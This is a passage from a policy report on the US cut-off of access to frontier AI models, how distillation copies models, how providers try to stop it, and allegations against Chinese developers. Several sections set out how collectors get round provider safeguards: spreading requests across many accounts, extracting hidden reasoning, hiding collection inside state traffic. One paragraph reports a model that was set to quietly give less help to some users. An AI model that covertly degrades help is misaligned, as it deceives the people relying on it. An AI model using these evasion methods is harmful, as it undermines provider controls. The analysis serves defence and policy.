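The order angered friendly governments. Organisations in several of their countries were using Mythos 5 to protect power, water and health systems. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not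 be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). At the G7 summit that week, several delegations and Lutnick discussed a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies. According to Clubic, the summit ended without an agreement, and Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

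Some Europeans doubted that Europe could soon build its own equivalent and preferred to bargain for access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center that Europe should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats over trade. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, suggests that middle powers pool what they control in the AI supply chain, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. Under either proposal, cutting off access would also harm the United States. A rival considering an American offer would probably look for something similar to withhold in return.

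### How revocable API access turned out to be

The episode shows that the United States can end API access worldwide within hours, even when the legal basis is doubtful. Export control specialists told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how most people use these models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the rules are hard to apply because the weights never leave American territory and only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. One reading of the order relies on the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it. It is unsettled whether this concept covers using a model. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same night, so the legal doubt didn't protect its customers.

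The cutoff was also crude, because Anthropic had to remove its American customers in order to remove foreigners, which harmed the country that issued the order. An agreement with a rival state could avoid this by giving the recipient's ministries their own accounts, which the provider could close without affecting other customers.

The episode is much less informative about what happens when a state loses a model it has come to depend on. Fable 5 had been available for only three days. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) judged that the immediate economic effect in Europe would be small, because probably no company there had yet built its business around the new models. Cutting off a tax authority after three years of daily use would have different effects, and there is no comparable case to learn from.

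By showing that it could withdraw access, the United States made its access less attractive. The foreign customers who lost Mythos 5 had broken no rule. They lost it because an American company had found a flaw in another American company's safeguards, and because the US government feared what third countries might do. A recipient that gave up part of its AI programme in exchange for access would need to believe that keeping its promises would preserve that access, but after June 2026 it could keep them all and still lose access because of someone else's conduct.

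In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the discovery of this "kill switch" will make it hard to persuade other countries to stop relying on Chinese models. China would be even harder to persuade, because it would have to slow down its own laboratories. Beijing already distrusts Anthropic's models. MacCarthy reports that it has told Chinese users to uninstall them, citing security flaws that would allow American surveillance.

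Ordinary sales seem to have suffered less. A French researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* says European businesses mostly still put performance ahead of sovereignty and continue to rely on American models and cloud services. That makes sense, because a company that loses access to one model can switch to another fairly quickly. The same evidence should worry a state more if it has stopped training frontier models, because it can't restart so easily.

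### Why a country is harder to cut off than an account

A provider can close one customer's account with a single decision, but to cut off a country it needs a rule for which customers belong to that country, and American companies don't agree on one. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the Financial Times reported in the summer of 2026 that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had been getting AI services from OpenAI and Google through subsidiaries in Singapore. The Pentagon has put all three parents on its list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The subsidiaries could still buy the services legally, because the list restricts what the Pentagon buys and export law on AI does not extend the restrictions on a parent company to its subsidiaries.

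Google allows customers to use its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong, but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. It has since suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Anthropic bans Chinese-owned companies wherever they are based. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could therefore use Google's services legitimately but not Anthropic's.

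Any single rule would have gaps or catch the wrong people. A rule based on location would not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. A rule based on ownership requires the provider to trace shareholders through several layers of companies, and it would also exclude a Chinese-owned hotel chain that only wants help with bookings. A rule based on nationality forced Anthropic to shut out everyone in June. Resellers add to the difficulty because they hide the real customer from the provider.

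The Atlantic Council compares this with the trade in spyware, where companies set up subsidiaries in other countries to escape export controls. QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers when Israel's controls restricted it. The think tank recommends requiring resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners, and involving allied governments. Both measures would help, but a determined intelligence service could still find a willing front company.

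These side routes weaken an official offer of access. If Chinese companies can already buy good models through Singapore, Beijing has less reason to make concessions to get them. The routes would also make a later cut-off less effective, because a ministry that lost its own account could send its less sensitive work through a company that still had one. A leading power that wanted to bargain with access would have to close most of these routes first, which would cost its own companies some sales.

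### What a cut-off cannot undo

When the provider cancels the foreign ministry's API key, the ministry keeps every answer it has saved and any software the model has written for it. If technicians have repaired forty flaws that the model found in the embassy message system, those repairs remain. The ministry could also use its saved answers to train a model of its own.

The leader's leverage over the recipient depends on what the recipient uses the model for. Checking an old program for flaws is largely a one-off job, so threatening to end access is much less effective once the job is done. Translating each day's embassy reports requires continued access, and the work would stop as soon as the service did. A leader that wanted lasting influence would therefore gain more from daily uses than from a single large audit, but a careful recipient would do the audit first.

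The provider's logs may still hold the last month of the ministry's requests, including the code of the message system, and the ministry cannot delete them.

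## How does distillation copy a model, and can a provider prevent it?

A ministry could use the answers it saves from a foreign model to train one of its own. In this process, called distillation, the foreign model is the teacher and the ministry's model is the student. Training adjusts the student's own weights until it gives similar answers to similar questions, so distillation copies only the abilities that the questions bring out. AI companies routinely distill their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the method as widely used in that year's frontier models, often with a large model teaching a smaller one. Providers object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

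### Learning from probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original form of distillation in 2015. Applying it to a language model requires seeing the probabilities the model calculates before it writes each token (a word or part of a word). The model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the teacher has read "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent. Someone who sees only the text learns that the answer is Canberra, but the probabilities also show that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne and that thousands of other words are implausible.

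Hinton's method makes these small differences easier to learn by dividing the scores by a "temperature", T, greater than one before applying softmax. At a temperature of two, the three probabilities become roughly 69, 21 and 10 per cent. The student reads the same text, its scores go through the same calculation, and training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in essentially this form:

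L = Σᵢ KL( softmax(zᵢ / T) ‖ softmax(sᵢ / T) )

Here zᵢ is the teacher's scores on example i and sᵢ is the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities and the sum runs over every possible token k. It is zero when the two match and large when the student assigns a low probability to a token that has a high probability under the teacher. If the student gave the three cities 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of two, the loss would be about 0.023.

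This form requires an API that returns scores or probabilities along with the text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that this information was widely available early on, but that many providers have since restricted it because of the risk of extraction.

### Learning from text, reasoning and grades

Without probabilities, a student can still learn from the text of the answers, and this is what most people now mean by distillation, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. The collector writes or gathers prompts, saves the teacher's answers, and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. The loss is

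L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token that the teacher chose at position t, and q is the probability that the student gave it. If the student gives Canberra 60 per cent, the loss is about 0.51, however it divides the rest between Sydney and Melbourne. Each token carries less information than a full set of probabilities, so the student needs more examples. But this method, a form of supervised fine-tuning, needs only ordinary answers, and a provider can't withhold those and still have a product.

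The same loss works much better on some texts than on others. If the answer to a hard maths problem is "42", a student trained on the answer alone learns almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. A reasoning trace, the working that a model produces before its final answer, shows which equation to set up and how to check the result. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, an August 2026 post, that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. OpenAI and Anthropic give customers the full final answer but only a summary of the model's reasoning.

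A strong model can also grade a student model's work in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a problem several times, the strong model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The API has to return only a score or a short verdict, so hiding probabilities and reasoning does little to prevent this. But the student needs grades throughout its training, which takes many requests. Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories gain much from using the strongest American models this way. Anthropic has reported some such use, but he thinks it involved few samples, and he considers grades too messy and a model like Fable too expensive for the purpose.

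### What a million answers would cost

At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or five billion tokens in total, would cost $250,000. A training set of that size is realistic. Lambert says supervised fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts, and RLHF Book lists OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and about ten billion tokens. Ten billion output tokens from Fable 5 would cost $500,000.

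Training a large model from scratch costs far more. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of chip time, according to Wang and colleagues. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $62 million, nearly 250 times the price of the million answers. This estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and a frontier run in 2026 probably costs much more. The $250,000 figure for the answers also leaves out the charge for reading the prompts and the price of answers that the collector throws away, and it assumes that the 5,000 tokens include any hidden reasoning the provider charges for. Someone also has to write the prompts, which Lambert says is now often the hardest part.

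The larger sum, however, pays for a model, while the smaller one pays only for a set of examples, which is useless without a student model that somebody has already paid to train.

Lambert's objection that grading is expensive is weaker when the customer is a state. By the same arithmetic, if a reinforcement learning run needed grades for twenty million attempts and the grader used 5,000 tokens on each, the bill would be $5 million. A company might well refuse to pay that for an unreliable signal, but a government could easily afford it. His other objection, that the grades are messy, applies to any customer.

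### How much a student gains

A model that has already learned a lot from ordinary text can quickly pick up the habit of following instructions, which is why early distillation results looked impressive. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca from LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and it followed instructions about as well as GPT-3.5 did. Vicuna's developers used 70,000 conversations and claimed 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) cites both cases as evidence of how serious the threat is. But the Vicuna figure was the developers' own assessment, and it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a difficult proof.

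Jiang's own experiment used Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model half the size from the same family, as the student. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in maths, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests. It solved 67.8 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 78.4 per cent for the teacher. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the student scored 91.5 per cent and the teacher 98.8 per cent. The student came fairly close to its teacher, but it was already a capable model, and none of the ten experiments tested it before training. They can therefore show whether a defence weakens distillation, but not how much distillation improved the student.

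*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what distillation contributes. The Oxford-led team trained the same base models on the same maths questions, using either distillation or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone gave higher accuracy than distillation alone in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best, but the team only had enough computing power to test this combination on models of up to three billion parameters (individual weights), which are far smaller than frontier models.

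They explain this result by measuring how often a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised that figure more than reinforcement learning did. The student had been trained on methods it would rarely have tried by itself, so it could solve more problems, though it still made many mistakes. Reinforcement learning on the student then made it use the successful methods more often.

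Lambert reaches a similar view from what the laboratories say about their work, though he gives no benchmark scores for the gain. He estimates that distillation now accounts for a smaller share of a model's final performance than it used to, because developers have expanded reinforcement learning so much. After a first round of fine-tuning on another model's answers, he says, a laboratory still has to generate and filter more examples and then run extensive reinforcement learning to reach the level of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The earlier GLM-5, for example, went through separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use, according to Lambert's survey of published recipes.

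He expects distillation to help most when a model enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A student model may have trained on plenty of physics text but few research problems worked through in full. Some good solutions could teach it to apply that physics, and its score would rise sharply because it started so low. General ability is much harder to copy. Five billion tokens is a small amount next to the trillions in a frontier model's original training text, and a million answers cover only a fraction of what the teacher can do. A student with a weak base model may copy the form of a proof without being able to carry out the steps.

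The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, either. Lambert notes that the leading open projects have struggled to use the most capable models in training, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. So a leader can't assume that the risk of distillation rises in step with the quality of the model it offers. It should worry more about the narrow gains, since a small set of answers about finding software flaws could matter more to its security than a large set about everything else.

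### Checking accounts and counting requests

To stop distillation, providers first try to identify who is doing it by comparing payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, reports that such metadata linked several campaigns to Chinese companies. It also reports that one campaign switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Account checks and Fable's stronger safeguards haven't ended the problem. The only misuse case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation.

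Rate limits slow a collector down but are hard to set. Collecting a million answers in a year takes about 2,740 requests a day, which a busy software company could easily make, so a lower limit would drive away legitimate customers. Wang and colleagues point out that heavy honest use and collection spread over many accounts can look alike in volume and content. To avoid blocking paying customers by mistake, providers set their detectors cautiously and miss some collectors.

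Reading requests one at a time doesn't help much either, since a researcher and a collector may ask for a proof of the same theorem. Javaheri and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across many related requests. If the collector uses many accounts in different places, it is difficult to do this quickly enough to stop a campaign, because the provider first has to work out which requests belong together.

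No one has published tests of account checks or rate limits comparable to the experiments on changing a model's output. Providers report the campaigns they catch, but outsiders don't know how many they miss.

### Hiding the reasoning

Jiang tested nine ways of changing the teacher's answers before the student saw them. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of defence. The last column gives the teacher's own maths score after the change, which indicates what an honest customer would lose.

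| Defence | Student, maths (%) | Student, programming (%) | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Free paraphrase of every answer | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |

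Removing the reasoning was the only defence that did much to protect the teacher, and it did so only in maths. Jiang suggests that it did little in programming because a program contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the code. The student also scored above 90 per cent on programming without any defence, which left little room for change.

The experiment probably exaggerates the seemingly prohibitive harm to honest customers. If the defence had removed only the working, the teacher's final answers would have stayed just as correct. Their accuracy fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, which suggests that the defence often damaged the answers too. If so, the student was also learning from damaged examples. Jiang ran the teacher in a mode where it wrote its working into the answer itself. Commercial reasoning models produce most of their working separately, so a provider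 can hide it and leave the answer intact. Hiding the working harms customers less, but it may also protect the provider less than Jiang's result implies.

Anthropic has tested the commercial version on its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's own report, Anthropic counts distillation as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement in programming, cyber-offence or biology. That threshold is low, since 10,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $2,500 at Fable 5's launch price, although records of long tasks could cost many times more.

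Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning and rewrites the remarks the model makes between tool calls. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrases remarks of 50 to 500 tokens in a shorter form. To test the two measures, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from the live service. The measures clearly reduced the gains from training in programming and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

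Anthropic and Jiang used very different programming tasks, which may explain why Anthropic saw an improvement while Jiang found that hiding the reasoning made no difference. Jiang's test, HumanEval+, asks for one short function at a time, and the finished function shows nearly everything a student needs. Anthropic used long tasks in which the model chooses what to inspect, runs commands and changes its plan, and much of the skill lies in decisions that the final program doesn't show. Hiding the reasoning may therefore protect the more advanced skill better than the simpler one, though it is hard to say by how much because the summary doesn't include Anthropic's scores.

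The company has since tightened access to the reasoning. Its API encrypts the reasoning it sends to customers, and their software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to continue without the earlier reasoning. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning or a linked account can reuse it.

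The rules are strictest for new accounts, where Anthropic sees the most abuse linked to distillation. Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 face the check on Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models, and every account faces it on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The check also affects honest developers, who may need to rewrite programs that shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through. Continuing without the earlier reasoning can also make answers much longer and therefore more expensive. A foreign government opening its first accounts would face these problems from the start.

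### Altering the answers

Paraphrasing answers gave no protection against distillation in Jiang's test. The student model trained on the most freely paraphrased answers did slightly better in maths than the one trained on the originals, probably by chance. Any paraphrase that is still correct and useful to a customer is also useful for training a student. Deliberately wrong answers made the student slightly worse at conversation but barely affected its maths or programming. A provider also could not justify giving wrong answers to a foreign hospital or power company that relied on the service.

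Antidistillation sampling is a subtler defence. It makes the teacher favour tokens that should make a student trained on the text perform worse, while trying to keep the answer useful. Libon and colleagues report that, on school-level maths problems, it reduced a student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent fall in the teacher's accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial service. They also found that both antidistillation sampling and summarised reasoning protect much less than they appeared to in earlier tests. Libon and colleagues conclude that any judgement of antidistillation sampling depends on how capable an attacker one assumes.

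If an API returns scores, the provider can add random noise to them only for accounts it suspects. Wang and colleagues' proposed system, Caliber, adjusts the noise to the typical gap between a model's two highest scores, because the same noise would ruin one model's answers and hardly affect another's. Across more than thirty combinations of models and tests, Caliber reduced accuracy to a chosen level with an average error between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent. Student models trained on the noisy scores generally got correspondingly worse. The provider can therefore degrade service to an account without banning it, but the method is of limited use for frontier models whose APIs no longer return scores.

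Secret alterations would be especially damaging in an agreement between states. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced that the model would quietly give less help to people using it to develop competing frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes its estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The measure was separate from the defences against distillation, which Anthropic said would be visible. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, and flagged requests now go openly to a weaker model. A rival government that knew of this would have reason to ask for a promise of no hidden changes, and a leading power that made this promise would lose some of the defences described in this section.

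Refusing to answer at all remains the most direct protection, because a student model can't learn from answers it never receives. Javaheri and colleagues consider it reasonable to block a whole dangerous field, and note that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters reportedly defeated one attempt to collect answers for training a rival model. But if the recipient wanted the model in order to repair its networks, such a block would withhold the answers it had bargained for.

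### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The provider uses a secret key to favour some tokens over others, by too little for a reader to notice. Given a long enough text, someone with the key can test whether the favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance. If a student model learns the pattern, the provider can look for it in the student's output.

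Watermarks don't prevent distillation, but they could provide evidence of it afterwards with little effect on honest customers. Jiang didn't test them, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that such patterns are often fragile. The leader also has to see the student's output to check it for a watermark. American investigators could get as much text as they wanted from a model that a Chinese company had released to the public, but they couldn't get any from a model that an army kept on a closed network.

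### When the customer is a state

A state with large-scale legitimate access could easily hide the collection of answers for distillation within its ordinary use. If 100,000 officials each sent twenty requests a day, they would receive two million answers daily, twice as many as in the cost example, and their ministries might archive them for ordinary reasons. Most would make poor training data, because a capable student model learns little from a summary of a letter. But somebody could add a few thousand difficult physics or programming problems each day without noticeably changing the total. Any rate limit high enough for the officials' work would also allow this collection.

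The provider would also know far more about this customer than about an anonymous one. An agreement could require the recipient to declare every account and the office that uses it, so the provider could examine all the requests together. That would remove the main obstacle to the detection that Javaheri and colleagues recommend. Thousands of unrelated physics problems would stand out if they came from a passport office, though not if they came from a university. But the recipient would have to accept this scrutiny of its daily work, and it could still collect answers through undisclosed accounts abroad.

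If a state breaks an agreement, the leader can reduce its allowance or withhold other benefits, whereas a front company that loses its accounts can open more under another name. The leader would need good evidence first, however. The provider sees the recipient's queries but not how it uses the answers, so proving that the recipient trained a model on them might require inspectors to read its training records or query its models. If the leader acted on suspicion alone, it could wreck an agreement that the recipient was keeping.

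The two sides would also need to agree on what to forbid. The risk report's definition of a "distillation attack", quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers unauthorised, systematic extraction by someone who gets round controls such as regional restrictions. A ministry using its own declared accounts wouldn't be getting round any controls, so it might fall outside that definition even if it trained a model on every answer it received. An outright ban on training would be clear but would also catch harmless uses, such as a small translation model that a ministry trained on its own translated letters.

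A limit on large training runs would only partly help. It would restrict the reinforcement learning that a student model needs to approach the frontier, and inspectors could look for the thousands of chips involved. But fine-tuning an existing model on five billion tokens takes far less computing power than training a new one. China already has strong base models, so it could fine-tune one on a frontier model's answers to improve a narrow skill, such as finding software flaws, and stay well below any limit meant for frontier training.

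## What do the allegations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers establish?

American companies and government agencies say that Chinese developers already train their models this way, using answers they had no permission to collect. The public accusations began with DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and investors began to ask why American companies needed to spend so much more. Later that month, OpenAI said it had seen indications that DeepSeek had distilled the models behind ChatGPT, as Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies* reported, but OpenAI did not publish its evidence.

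### The accusations in order

In a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and said it had detected new, disguised ways of getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies from account metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans.

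The White House adopted the charge in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told federal agencies that mostly Chinese actors were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that he planned to share information about the campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate. An analyst quoted there says these beliefs are shaping American policy whether or not anyone has fully substantiated them.

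On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, soon after it released Kimi K3. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

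Three more documents followed in September. Anthropic published much higher counts and added Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime to its list. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation also named StepFun in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of a July campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

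| Developer | Exchanges in Anthropic's February and June statements | Exchanges in its September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June 2026) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | No count | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
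| Xiaomi | No count | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic produced every number in the table and describes each as a minimum. No outsider has verified them. Alibaba's two periods overlap, so its two figures can't be added together.

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which repeats the earlier figures and does not independently confirm them. Its headline total is 44.8 million exchanges. The report labels the counts for each company as unverified allegations from the provider and notes that they add up to 45.35 million. The gap probably comes from rounding, because adding the 28.8 million for Alibaba to Anthropic's February figure of "over 16 million" gives 44.8 million.

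### What the accused have said

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding such answers in the last stage of that model's training. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 was not trained to copy reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. These statements cover only the original R1 and its base model, so they don't address Anthropic's later allegations.

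In July, Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter.

The Chinese government's first direct reply came from the Commerce Ministry after K3's release. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the ministry said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably because copying ought to take longer. This is a weak general defence, since fine-tuning comes late in a model's development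 and can be quick.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They made no concrete commitments.

In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance said that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough. A lawsuit would have let the defendants examine those companies' logs.

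### DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges

DeepSeek is the best known of the accused developers, but its 150,000 exchanges were the smallest of Anthropic's February counts. That is less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek generated with its own models to distil R1's abilities into smaller ones. One of those smaller models improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a popular mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In some of the 150,000 exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers rather than write worked solutions, and in others it asked for replies to political questions that would satisfy Chinese censors.

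Lambert responded to the February accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that a small team had collected them without most of their colleagues knowing. Just Security takes the February disclosures as clear evidence that China's efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone, but so few exchanges can't support that conclusion about DeepSeek.

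If the September count is right and DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks, its use had grown to at least eighty times the February total, and Lambert's judgement no longer applies. However, many of those exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as its own, while keeping exchanges for training. The count therefore includes exchanges made to serve customers as well as those made to collect training data.

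A single task can also involve dozens of exchanges, because a programming agent may send a new request after every command it runs. At fifty exchanges per task, 12.1 million exchanges would come to only about 240,000 tasks, though that would still be a very useful training set.

### The advisory's list of models

The three agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model on which it built R1. The original V3 came out in December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025. Ten of the twelve have identifiable release dates:

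| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't the names of any OpenAI products. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

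So only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to help train the original R1, the one that shocked investors. DeepSeek kept the same names for later versions, with a revised R1 in May 2025 and updates to V3 through the rest of that year, and the agencies may have treated all the versions as one. But the dates they give would still be wrong, because nobody outside Anthropic could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The agencies may well have secret evidence, but what they published is too careless about dates to show how DeepSeek made the original R1.

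The section on Moonshot is flawed in a different way, because it includes GPT-oss-20b among the models the company distilled. OpenAI released that model's weights in 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use it, so Moonshot did not need false accounts to train on its answers.

NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Buying that data can't have added much. Even at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000, less than four per cent of the $5.6 million. The agencies' objection is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to develop the same abilities itself, but they give no estimate of that.

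### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

According to the advisory, Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. Fable 5 had been available from 9 June until the night of 12 June, and again from 1 July. Moonshot therefore had about eighteen days to collect answers from Fable 5 before releasing K3, and the last fifteen came when it would normally have been testing a nearly finished model.

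It was possible to collect the data in eighteen days. During one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude. That rate would yield about 540,000 answers in eighteen days, over half the number of prompts that Lambert considers typical for a fine-tuning set. A later report also suggests that Chinese developers can work quickly. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* cites a story in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that two models released in October had benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only about six weeks earlier.

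Anthropic's own report gives the claim little support, though. It says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older and less capable line of models than Fable. It describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. The agencies may have seen traffic that Anthropic did not, perhaps through a cloud company. If they are right, Fable 5 could have helped with the final refinements to K3, but Moonshot must have built nearly all of K3 before Fable 5 existed.

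### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations. It competes with the companies it accuses, supports export controls on chips, and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Most of the alleged activity would also show up only in Anthropic's own logs. Evidence from other sources is therefore especially useful, and there is a fair amount of it.

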